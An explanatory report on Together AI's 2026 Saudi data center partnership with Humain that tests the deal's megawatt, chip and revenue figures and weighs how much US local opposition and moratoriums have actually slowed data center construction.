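# Together AI's Saudi data center deal and the US backlash against data centers

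## What did Together AI announce, and who is involved?

Together AI is a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses and rents out the specialised chips those models need. On 31 August 2026 it announced a partnership with Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. The plan includes a new data center in Saudi Arabia with a capacity of 250 megawatts (MW), roughly the electricity demand of a mid-sized city's homes.

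Together AI's Saudi contract drew interest beyond the technology press because it came while residents and local governments across the United States were fighting new data centers. Some places had adopted moratoriums, which are legal pauses on approving or building data centers. Several news outlets reported the Saudi project as a result of this opposition, and one described the company as "fleeing" it.

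### The announcement in Riyadh

Together AI and Humain presented the deal on stage at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Their press release describes a partnership that would connect Humain's computers in Saudi Arabia with customers around the world. Humain provides the infrastructure and capital, and Together AI provides its software platform and the developers who already use it. The companies said they chose Saudi Arabia partly because it has power available, while access to power limits the growth of AI almost everywhere. They also said computers there can respond to users in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with little delay. They expect the partnership to bring in over $5 billion of gross annualized revenue in its first year. That figure is sales over a short period scaled up to twelve months, before the partners take their shares.

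Together AI was one of several partners Humain presented that day. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt announced work on 100 MW of a larger data center on the Red Sea coast, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). The American firms AMD and Cisco said their joint venture with Humain would add as much as 250 MW from 2027. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure* treats that project as separate from Together AI's, although their figures are easy to confuse. To those attending, the day probably looked like a sales drive by Humain, with Together AI as one of the customers it had won.

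Humain was sixteen months old. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025, a day before President Trump opened a Gulf tour at an investment forum in Saudi Arabia (Fortune, 2025). The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set up the company and owns most of it, and the state oil company Saudi Aramco owns the rest. The crown prince chairs both Humain and the fund, and Tareq Amin is Humain's chief executive. Besides data centers, Humain offers an Arabic AI model named Allam, a chat product and its own computers, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). It aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would place it third in the world, behind the United States and China, according to Fortune (2025).

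### How the press told it

The New York Times covered the American side of the story in its own report the same Monday. Vipul Ved Prakash, Together AI's chief executive, told the paper that more and more communities do not want data centers nearby and that, with so many cancellations and moratoriums, "U.S. capacity is becoming even more constrained". Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad*, a short digest of the Times report, puts the growing demand for electricity, chips and data centers first and local opposition second, as something that makes the shortage worse.

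Other outlets tied the deal more directly to the backlash. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* also includes Prakash's remark and calls the Saudi deal "a convenient way to skirt growing opposition". The full headline of the Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026) adds that the motive is "to avoid US data center backlash". The article opens more carefully, saying that the company is expanding "as technology companies face growing resistance", without claiming that the resistance caused the expansion.

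Three different claims were in circulation by the end of the day. Prakash's was that opposition makes computing capacity scarcer in the United States. According to the Examiner's headline, Together AI was going to Saudi Arabia to avoid that opposition. The third claim was that the company is leaving, which is the literal meaning of "fleeing".

The press release does not support this last claim. It does not mention moving the headquarters or closing American sites, and the companies present the Saudi data center as "an additional option" for customers. They do not mention American opposition either, but that omission is weak evidence about motive, because a company on stage in Riyadh with a state-owned partner has little reason to bring up zoning disputes at home. Prakash was willing to discuss those disputes with a reporter, so the interview is better evidence of motive than the release.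 Neither document gives any sign that the company is leaving the United States.

### Megawatts, chips and models

Operators measure a data center by the electrical power it can draw, because power limits how many computers can run at once. A thousand megawatts make one gigawatt (GW). Some of the power goes to cooling and other overhead, and the part that reaches the computers is called the IT load. Companies do not always say whether they are quoting total power or IT load, so two correct figures for the same site can differ.

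Running at full capacity for a year, a 250 MW data center would use about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes. It would be a big addition to the Middle East's total data center capacity, which Techstrong IT put at about 400 MW at the end of 2025, without giving a source. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* describes another Humain plan, with about 27,000 chips for 84 MW. That is about 3 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, or as much as two electric space heaters use.

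An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time. The usual type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. Its Blackwell Ultra has 160 computing modules with more than 130 cores each, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM inks $240M infrastructure deal with AI-optimized cloud operator Together AI* (2026). It performs 15 quadrillion operations a second in a low-precision number format. Manufacturers mount eight of these chips on one board and link many boards into a cluster. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute". The US government controls where the most advanced chips may go, so sending them to Saudi Arabia requires an export license, which is official permission to ship controlled goods abroad.

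Customers want compute for training and inference. Training builds a model, or adjusts an existing one, by changing its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A large training job can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which it does one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training can run wherever there is power because no user is waiting on each step, but inference for a product like a voice assistant benefits from being near users, who notice delay. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Together AI* that the company's site in Sweden cuts 50 to 70 milliseconds from each exchange with users in northern and central Europe.

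Together AI mostly runs open-weight models (companies often call them "open source"). Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models. A proprietary model is available only through its owner or the owner's partners. Open-weight models generally trailed proprietary ones two years ago but have since narrowed the gap on some tests. Channel Insider's *IBM Cloud to Host $240M Together AI Inference Cluster* cites Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, as one that now competes on some software-engineering evaluations. The narrower gap helps Together AI, because a business that can get nearly the same quality from an open-weight model needs somebody to run it. But any rival can download the same model, so a hosting company has to compete on price, speed and the amount of compute it can offer.

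### How Together AI earns its money

Prakash, Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Christopher Ré founded Together AI in 2022. Only a few companies could still afford the clusters needed to train large models, and the founders wanted to give other teams access to both the machines and the data, according to AI Engineer's *Agents at Scale*. One of their early projects was RedPajama, an open dataset for training language models. The company's staff page, *Building the AI Native Cloud*, lists Tri Dao as a fifth founder. He joined as chief scientist in July 2023 and had earlier helped develop FlashAttention, a method for speeding up a central step in language models. Prakash came from business, and his biography in the Milken Institute's *Vipul Ved Prakash* mentions Cloudmark, an anti-spam company that Proofpoint bought, and Topsy, a social media search company that Apple bought in 2013.

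Today the company sells three services. The first is hosted inference, in which developers send requests over the internet and Together AI runs an open-weight model to answer them. Developers can share machines with other customers, reserve dedicated ones, or accept slower answers for up to half off the price (Deutscher, 2026, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*). The second is fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on a customer's own data. The third is renting out clusters of up to thousands of chips, on which customers can train whatever models they like.

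On the marketplace run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Together AI charges by the million tokens for shared inference and fine-tuning, and by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) for dedicated machines. Sacra puts the rate for Nvidia's B200 chip at $4.00 to $5.50 per hour, depending on how long the customer commits. At those rates, a chip rented around the clock would bring in about $35,000 to $48,000 a year.

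Sacra's analysts estimate that Together AI gets 30 to 40% of its revenue from per-token sales and the rest from renting out chips. Revenue was running at about $1 billion a year in February 2026. About $45 of every $100 in sales remains after direct costs, which are mainly for chips. Much of the company's engineering aims to widen that margin by getting more tokens out of each chip. Deutscher describes one technique, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts an answer and a large model checks and corrects it. Checking takes less time than writing from scratch. Together AI's version keeps adapting the small model to what customers ask for, and the company claims that it can speed up some workloads by 400%.

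This makes Together AI a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips and the software to run models on them. The established competitors are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *The Race to Rent Out Nvidia Chips in the Cloud Intensifies*, by Palazzolo, Ma and colleagues, describes the standard neocloud model, in which a company buys Nvidia's chips, installs them in data centers and rents them to AI developers. The article reports that Together AI was late to adopt this model. For most of its history, it leased chips from companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, added its own software and resold the combination. It began moving towards data centers of its own only in July 2025, when a site in Maryland opened.

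Together AI still rents a great deal of computing capacity. On 11 August 2026, twenty days before the event in Riyadh, IBM announced a $240 million deal to provide it with a large cluster of Nvidia chips through IBM's cloud in the first half of 2027. According to SiliconANGLE's report on that deal, Together AI's platform processes about 400 trillion tokens a month, or some 150 million every second. Together AI had just raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion, in a round led by Saudi Aramco's venture arm.

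Like the IBM agreement, the Saudi one has someone else provide the chips while Together AI brings the software and customers, but it is much larger. For a company that gets capacity this way, a foreign site is primarily another supplier, and signing with one does not mean giving up the others. American opposition to data centers may still have influenced which supplier it signed with, but Together AI was also expanding at home. Sacra lists another data center, in Memphis, as forthcoming, and 200 MW of power that the company has secured across North America.

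## What does the agreement provide, and do its figures add up?

Humain provides the chips, electricity and data center, and Together AI pays Humain part of what customers spend. Neither company has published the contract. Nearly everything known about it comes from their press release or from what Together AI told the New York Times.

### Where the figures come from

The release from Together AI and Humain gives the 250 MW and $5 billion figures, but not the number of chips, the delivery dates or the revenue split. According to Business Report's summary of the Times article, Together AI will receive 250 MW of electricity and 120,000 chips, roughly tripling its data center capacity. If adding 250 MW triples the total, the company had about 125 MW before.

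Techstrong IT adds that 7,000 chips are due by November 2026 and the full allocation in 2027. It also reports that Humain will get a share of the revenue, without giving a percentage. The article names no source for either point, but its other figures match those in the Times, so these details probably come from there too.

The $5 billion figure appears in both the release and the Times, but the Washington Examiner reports that Together AI gave the Times the figure, so the two aren't independent sources. Business Report's digest also changed the release's "gross annualized revenue" to the looser "annual business," and the two could differ by billions of dollars.

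Middle East AI News (2026) writes that the deal gives Together AI what it needs to expand its inference infrastructure 50-fold, which is also hard to believe. If total capacity grows from 125 MW to 375 MW and all of it goes to inference, a 50-fold increase would mean that inference runs on 7.5 MW today. That is very little for a company that earns about a third of its revenue from inference sold by the token.

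### The first 7,000 chips

The first batch is just under 6% of the total and would need about 15 MW. It was due by November. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that the chips had arrived or that they were late. The lack of reports is weak evidence either way, since companies often announce a cluster only when customers are using it.

Humain had AI chips running by then. AMD (2026) announced on the day of the Together AI deal that a cluster of its MI355X chips was live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Humain also runs a cloud on Nvidia's B300, the server version of Blackwell Ultra. Together AI could be selling time on either system without having announced it.

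Humain's October plan with Nvidia includes a batch of chips of almost the right size, but it is probably meant for Humain's own cloud. EconoTimes reports a first phase of 14 MW, or about 6,000 B300s, starting in the last quarter of 2026. The plan assigns another 20 MW of later chips to Humain's cloud, and the two amounts add up to 34 MW. That is close to the roughly 35 MW that Humain wants the cloud to reach by mid-2027, according to Middle East AI News. Together AI could still be one of the cloud's customers.

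The October plan also includes 50 MW for an American customer, with a target date of June 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name the customer. At the plan's ratio of chips to power, 50 MW is about 15,000 chips, or one eighth of what Together AI expects. Together AI and Humain's other American partners are all obvious candidates to be the customer. The arrangement was still subject to a final agreement in October.

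### Power for 120,000 chips

Dividing 250 MW by 120,000 chips gives about 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per chip. That has to power the chip and its share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking. If the 250 MW is the site's total power, that power must also cover cooling.

Humain's other projects show how much power recent chips need. The October plan works out at 2.3 kW for each B300 and 3.3 kW for each Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. An earlier plan, which EnterpriseAM described, put 18,000 Nvidia chips in a 50 MW data center, or 2.8 kW each. At the October plan's rates, 120,000 B300s would need 280 MW, and the same number of Vera Rubins would need 400 MW.

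So the two figures roughly agree if most of the chips are B300s or similar. But if Together AI is getting mostly Vera Rubins, which Humain plans to install in 2027, when most of the delivery is due, 250 MW would be enough for only about 75,000 chips. Some of the 120,000 may be chips that use less power, which could reconcile the figures. The press release stresses Humain's "multi-chip" infrastructure, and Humain has agreements with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia.

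The fit also depends on whether the 250 MW is the site's total power or only its IT load. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, asks the data centers it finances to aim for a power usage effectiveness, or ratio of total power to IT load, of 1.4 or better, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). If the 250 MW were total power, a ratio of 1.4 would leave 179 MW for the computers, or 1.5 kW per chip, well below any of Humain's other plans. The 250 MW is therefore more likely to be IT load, in which case the whole site might draw up to 350 MW.

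### Five billion dollars a year

If 120,000 chips bring in $5 billion a year, each one earns about $41,700, or $4.76 for every hour of the year. No operator sells every hour, because customers come and go and machines break down. If Together AI sells 70% of the hours, it has to charge an average of about $6.80 for each hour sold.

Current rents are well above that. In late November 2026 Together AI charged $11.49 an hour for a B300 on demand and from $9.89 for one reserved in advance. For the older B200 it charged $9.29 on demand and from $7.99 reserved, roughly twice the range that Sacra estimated. These prices are in line with the market. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the going rates on 28 November at $10.85 for a B300 and $9.52 for a B200.

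But list prices overstate what a cloud company earns on an average hour. Together AI offers the same chips at half the on-demand rate to customers who let it take them back at five minutes' notice, according to its *Introducing preemptible compute*. Some rivals charge much less. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, has shown B300s from $3.51 and AMD's MI355X from $4.50. These are the lowest offers on the market, and some may be for interruptible machines or small quantities.

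The table gives the share of all hours that Together AI would have to sell at each price for 120,000 chips to bring in $5 billion.

| Price | Dollars per chip-hour | Hours it must sell |
|---|---|---|
| B300, Together AI, on demand | 11.49 | 41% |
| B300, market rate (EconoTimes) | 10.85 | 44% |
| B300, Together AI, lowest reserved price | 9.89 | 48% |
| B200, Together AI, lowest reserved price | 7.99 | 60% |
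| B300, Together AI, interruptible | 5.75 | 83% |
| MI355X, cheapest offer (GPUTable) | 4.50 | 106% |
| B300, cheapest offer (GPUTable) | 3.51 | 136% |

The forecast looks conservative at November's prices. Together AI could reach $5 billion at its lowest reserved price for a B300 even with half of the chips idle. But it would fall short at the cheapest offers on the market, even if it sold every hour of chip time.

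But most of the chips arrive in 2027, so next year's prices matter more than this year's, and the market showed signs of weakness in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and expects new US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips to free up more capacity. In the last full week of November, prices fell by 5.7% for the B300 but rose by 4.7% for the B200 and almost 15% for the older H200.

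At 70% use, the average price of a B300 could fall 37% from its late-November level before revenue dropped below the forecast $5 billion. SpaceX's cut was 29%. Revenue would stay above the forecast after one more cut of that size across the market, but would fall below it after a second.

Renting out chips is also only part of the business. A chip that uses efficient software to produce tokens for many customers can earn more than its hourly rent. The difference could be large, but outsiders can't quantify it because the company has not published revenue per chip for its token business.

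### What "annualized" leaves open

The forecast is annualized, so Together AI and Humain could meet it with one month of about $417 million in sales at any point in the first year. They have not said when that year begins. Middle East AI News takes it to be the first year of operation, which is the natural reading, but operation could begin with the first 7,000 chips or with the completed data center.

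The choice matters. In a year that starts with the first batch, 7,000 chips might work for eight months and all 120,000 for the remaining four. At $41,700 per chip per year, customers would pay about $1.9 billion over that year, but the partners could still correctly report that annualized revenue had reached $5 billion.

Even so, the deal would be a large jump for Together AI. Press reports in mid-2026 put its annual bookings, the yearly value of its signed customer contracts, at $1.15 billion. The Saudi forecast is more than four times that, from only twice the company's existing capacity. Together AI's existing 125 MW or so brought in about $9 million of bookings per megawatt, and the Saudi chips would have to bring in $20 million per megawatt.

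Newer chips may explain much of the difference. The market rate for an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, was $2.95 an hour in late November, little more than a quarter of the rate for a B300. A company would earn far less per megawatt from older data centers with many H100s than from a new one full of B300s. Some of the existing capacity may also have been too new to have customers by mid-2026.

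Finding the customers may be harder than getting the price. Together AI took four years to build a business of about $1 billion a year and would have to add several times as much in roughly one year. *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the July funding round to surging demand for compute to run open-weight models. Humain says customers already use over 90% of its Nvidia cluster, but that cluster is small, and the customers Humain has named include a Saudi ministry. This evidence gives little indication of whether businesses in Europe and elsewhere will rent 120,000 chips in Saudi Arabia.

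### What Together AI keeps

Humain's share comes out of the $5 billion first, and Together AI then has to pay its engineers, sales staff and other running costs from the rest. If Humain's share were 60%, for example, Together AI would keep $2 billion. If the Saudi business had the margin Sacra estimates for the whole company, about $2.25 billion would remain after direct costs. The actual split could be quite different, because Humain is providing almost all of the expensive equipment.

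Sharing revenue also changes who loses when chips sit idle. For example, a chip might rent for $10 an hour. Under an ordinary lease, Together AI might pay its supplier $5 for every hour, sold or unsold. Under a 50% revenue share, it would pay $5 only for each hour it sells. If it sells every hour, the two arrangements cost the same. If it sells half of them, its income averages $5 an hour, and it would pay all of that under the lease but only $2.50 under the revenue share. The result would be the same if it sold every hour but the rental price fell to $5.

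Humain carries the loss in that case, because its own costs do not fall with sales. On 8 November it signed a loan of up to $293 million from Infra to buy chips for about 25 MW of IT load, according to Nexithon Technologies, and it will have to repay what it borrows whether or not anyone rents them. (There is no sign that these particular chips are for Together AI.)

A revenue share can also give Together AI a reason to fill the Saudi chips last. Chips it has already leased elsewhere cost the same whether busy or idle, while running work in Saudi Arabia means paying Humain a share of the revenue. Together AI therefore earns more by using the leased chips when a customer does not mind where its work runs. If demand were weak, the Saudi data center would probably lose work first.

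Humain could protect itself by requiring a minimum payment from Together AI, and its lender, Infra, gives it a reason to want one. Infra's published criteria require a project to have at least half its capacity under contract, or in advanced negotiation, when the financing closes, and an agreement to share revenue is a weaker promise than a commitment to pay. The companies have not said whether Together AI owes a minimum. A high minimum would move much of the risk back to Together AI and make the arrangement more like a normal lease.

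### Which 250 megawatts?

The press release announces "the construction of a new 250 megawatt data center", while Gizmodo reports access to 250 MW "from data centers located inside Saudi Arabia" and doesn't mention a new building. Both may be partly right. A data center can't be built between the end of August and November, so the first 7,000 chips would have to go into an existing building. The release also describes computing "in data centers throughout the Kingdom" and lists the new site as one part of the partnership. Together AI will most likely start in Humain's existing buildings and get most of its capacity from the new one during 2027.

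That schedule would be fast, with at most sixteen months between the announcement and the last chips. It is more plausible if the project was already under way, and Humain has several other projects of exactly the same size.

One is the combined capacity that Humain expects at Riyadh and Dammam by early 2027, which Techstrong IT also puts at 250 MW. The date would suit Together AI. But if Together AI took all 250 MW, Humain would have none left there for its own cloud or other customers, so these sites could probably supply only some of what Together AI needs.

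The joint venture with AMD and Cisco also plans up to 250 MW. AMD's announcement does not mention Together AI, but separate contracts could involve the same machines, since AMD sells chips to Humain and Together AI sells computing time to customers. A complete overlap is unlikely, though, because the joint venture expects its first capacity only in the second half of 2027, and Together AI is supposed to have its full allocation before the end of that year.

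A construction contract is a better candidate. Nexithon Technologies reports that the Saudi firm Al Moammar Information Systems has a contract to build an AI data center for Humain, which was enlarged from 50 MW to 250 MW and is valued at more than 8.77 billion riyals (about $2.3 billion). Another firm, Edarat, is designing and supervising the additional 200 MW. Humain and Infra also signed a non-binding framework for financing 250 MW in January 2026, seven months before Together AI appeared on stage in Riyadh.

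If Together AI's data center is the one in that contract, its deal gave Humain a large customer for a building that was already planned. If it is a separate project, Humain has to complete at least two sites of this size at about the same time. The companies have not named the site, so anyone who adds up Humain's announcements may be counting some of the same megawatts several times.

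## How much data center building has opposition stopped in the United States?

Local moratoriums had held up only about 2 GW of American data centers by October 2026, while developers had more than 50 GW under construction. Moratoriums were multiplying, as Prakash said, but many cover places where nobody was about to build. The larger effect may come in 2028 and later, because voters in November elected governors who want to pause new projects in some of the biggest markets.

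### What the polls asked

Between 2 and 18 March 2026, Gallup asked Americans for the first time whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% were opposed, including 48% strongly, and 27% were in favor, including 7% strongly. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. The data center question had four possible answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's surveys in this series usually reach about 1,000 adults by telephone.

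The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a similar question twice. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. Support fell from 21% to 14%. Most people answered online, and the margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

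In March, Gallup put opposition at 71% and Annenberg put it at 49%, probably mostly because the two polls offered different answers. Annenberg let respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of them did so in the summer. Gallup offered no middle answer. The results were closer on strong opposition, which Gallup put at 48% and Annenberg, in the summer, at 44%. Nearly half of Americans strongly oppose a local data center, and many others lean against one when a poll offers no middle answer.

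Annenberg's 12-point rise is good evidence of a real change, because Annenberg asked the same question both times, about four months apart. People seem to be reacting to the data centers more than to AI itself. Opinions of AI in general hardly changed over the same period, and heavy users of AI were about as likely to oppose a local data center (60%) as people who had not used it in the past month (64%).

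Neither poll can show how much building people would stop. Most respondents probably had no particular project in mind, and a survey doesn't show who would attend a zoning hearing. Someone can also oppose a data center next door and welcome one two counties away.

Polls that asked a wider question show that much of the opposition goes beyond people's own neighborhoods. In September, 47% of Republicans told The New York Times and Siena College that they opposed building data centers for AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Donald Trump says data centre companies should pay communities a 'dividend'*. That is slightly below the 54% who opposed a local one in Annenberg's summer survey. In Ohio, 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction in a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell (2026) cites in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

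### How opponents stop a project

A developer needs several permissions before it can build, and opponents can try to block any of them. The first is often rezoning, in which a local government changes the permitted use of a piece of land, for example from farming to industry. Building permits and a grid connection come later. A site with its own gas turbines also needs a state air permit.

Opponents have the best chance of stopping a data center at the rezoning stage, when the developer has spent little and can still go elsewhere. Residents fill the hearing, and the council may refuse the application or the developer may withdraw it to avoid a refusal. If the council approves it, residents can sue. Opponents in Prince William County, Virginia, sued over a planned campus of more than 2,000 acres, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper notice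 of the hearing. Compass, one of the developers, later withdrew from the county (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, 2026).

A moratorium stops applications before they reach a hearing. On 9 November, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause on accepting rezoning and building-permit applications for data centers until the end of June 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Memphis, where Together AI plans a site, also has a temporary pause.

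Some places have adopted data center moratoriums before anyone proposed a specific project there. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted one after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town across the state line. Both cases are in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

Ballot measures are harder to undo than council bans. In June voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centers with 86% in favor, according to Governing. The city council had already passed its own ban, which a later council could have repealed. Only another public vote can lift the new one. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a measure on the November ballot would require voters to approve any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. A developer had proposed an $8 billion,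 800 MW campus there, according to Ballotpedia (2026), a website that tracks American elections.

### Counting bans and blocked projects

American communities adopted more than 300 bans and moratoriums on data centers from 2023 through June 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). The great majority dated from 2026, and most were in the Midwest and South. The count probably comes from The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*.

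*Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, by the cooling equipment company Iceotope, lists at least 42 local bans between 2 June and 29 July, or about five a week. Iceotope calls this a working list, not a census. In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 bans, moratoriums or resolutions between June and late October, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

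These totals are a poor guide to how much building the bans prevent, because a ban in a county with no proposals counts as much as one in a major market. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at four Indiana counties with moratoriums and found no data centers and only early-stage plans. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the country's first statewide moratorium, which the governor vetoed in April, but developers had less than 5 MW planned in the state.

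New York's moratorium is more serious. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order pausing for up to a year new data centers that need more than 50 MW, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were waiting for grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

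Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, also counts projects, and newspapers usually quote its figures. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly equal to the total for all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 over the same months, Fortune (2026) reported. In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). It's not clear why, but developers may have started avoiding places that oppose data centers, or the first quarter may have been unusual.

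Builders started $46.5 billion of data center construction in the first quarter, according to ConstructConnect's *Gallup Survey Finds Local Opposition to Data Centers as U.S. Construction Surges* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable to the announced budgets of the projects opponents stopped, which total nearly three times as much. A developer's announced budget can cover ten years of expansion and all the chips, while a construction start usually covers only the building work about to begin.

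The quarterly totals also combine blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered the period through March 2025, listed them separately, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions were the same in the first half of 2026, opposition would have blocked about $56 billion of projects and delayed about $142 billion. This is a rough guess, because opponents are now better organized and may be winning more often.

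SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, checked whether each project in an area with a moratorium still needed an approval that the moratorium withheld. In September, it estimated that about 1.5 GW of the 20 GW in these projects faced a delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By mid-October, the estimate was 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, in three projects (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the missing approval until the moratorium had ended.

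The 2.3 GW is about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. But the estimate covers only local moratoriums and projects that the firm already considered likely. It leaves out projects whose developers withdrew an early application, or never applied because they expected local opposition. Data Center Watch catches more of those cases, but it also counts plans that might have failed without opposition. The real loss is probably between the two estimates. For data centers due by the end of 2027, it is likely to be closer to the SemiAnalysis figure, because most of them were already under construction.

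### What developers are still building

Developers had 56.7 GW of data centers under construction in the United States in early November, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). That is more than 200 times the size of Together AI's Saudi project. Barkin and colleagues expected 33.8 GW to open in 2027 in the 20 largest states, and about three-quarters of it was already under construction.

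Satellite pictures support the general point. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses in advanced construction, totaling more than 24 GW and all due in 2027. On most of them, workers had already installed the outdoor cooling and electrical equipment, and a zoning board is unlikely to stop a campus at that stage.

Even so, customers were struggling to find space. The vacancy rate in the main American markets was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, despite record construction, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). At that rate, customers take almost all the space as soon as it opens. CBRE also found that local approvals had begun to limit new sites, along with power and fiber connections. With building at a record, fast-growing demand must explain a large part of the shortage. Opposition may make it worse, but the market would probably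 be tight without it.

### Delays with other causes

In spring 2026 several news sites reported that half of the data centers planned for the year had been delayed or canceled, as in Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*. The claim goes back to Sightline Climate, a research firm. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the firm had said only that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays, because builders had not yet started on as much as 11 GW and a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

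Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that even the cautious version is misleading. They say Sightline's list leans towards big public announcements, many from inexperienced developers who had no realistic chance of opening a data center in 2026. One company announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open that year, but its website has little except a contact button. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for data centers that the hyperscalers build themselves by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented ones by less than 5%. The firm sells those forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but its explanation fits the amount of construction that others have counted.

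Data center delays often have causes other than local opposition. Sightline found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed, and its analyst linked delays to shortages of labor and equipment, according to Latitude Media (2026). Communities adopted the great majority of their bans in 2026, so bans can explain few of the 2025 delays.

Electrical equipment is one bottleneck. A data center needs large transformers, which change the voltage of grid power, and switchgear, which routes the power and cuts it off in a fault. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* puts the wait for a power transformer at 128 to 144 weeks. Introl is a contractor with services to sell, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it is right, a developer that orders a transformer at the start of an 18-month construction job will finish the building about a year before the transformer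 arrives.

Some developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but gas turbines also take years to arrive. Others underestimate the work. The neocloud Nebius and its developer planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site in four months. It took ten or eleven months, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, because suppliers were late and the cooling and electrical systems took longer to install than the walls.

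A project can also face both opposition and technical problems. Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was going to generate its own electricity with gas turbines. State regulators decided that the planned emissions were too close to the threshold for a stricter permit. They also received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but need just as reliable a supply of gas, and the pipeline to supply it did not exist yet. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators opened a full review after environmental groups intervened and the state's historic preservation office had not signed off.

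Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, though Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. The campus needed a pipeline regardless of the opposition, but opponents slowed every review. The project could therefore be counted as delayed by opposition or by missing infrastructure. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, judged in August that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were.

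### What changed in November

On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry, according to Trapnell. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua and four other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, and four more banned any that use over 25 MW. Greenwood cites a Ballotpedia count in which 46 of 47 local votes over the whole year favored tighter controls. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were mainly worried about electricity costs, land use and local control.

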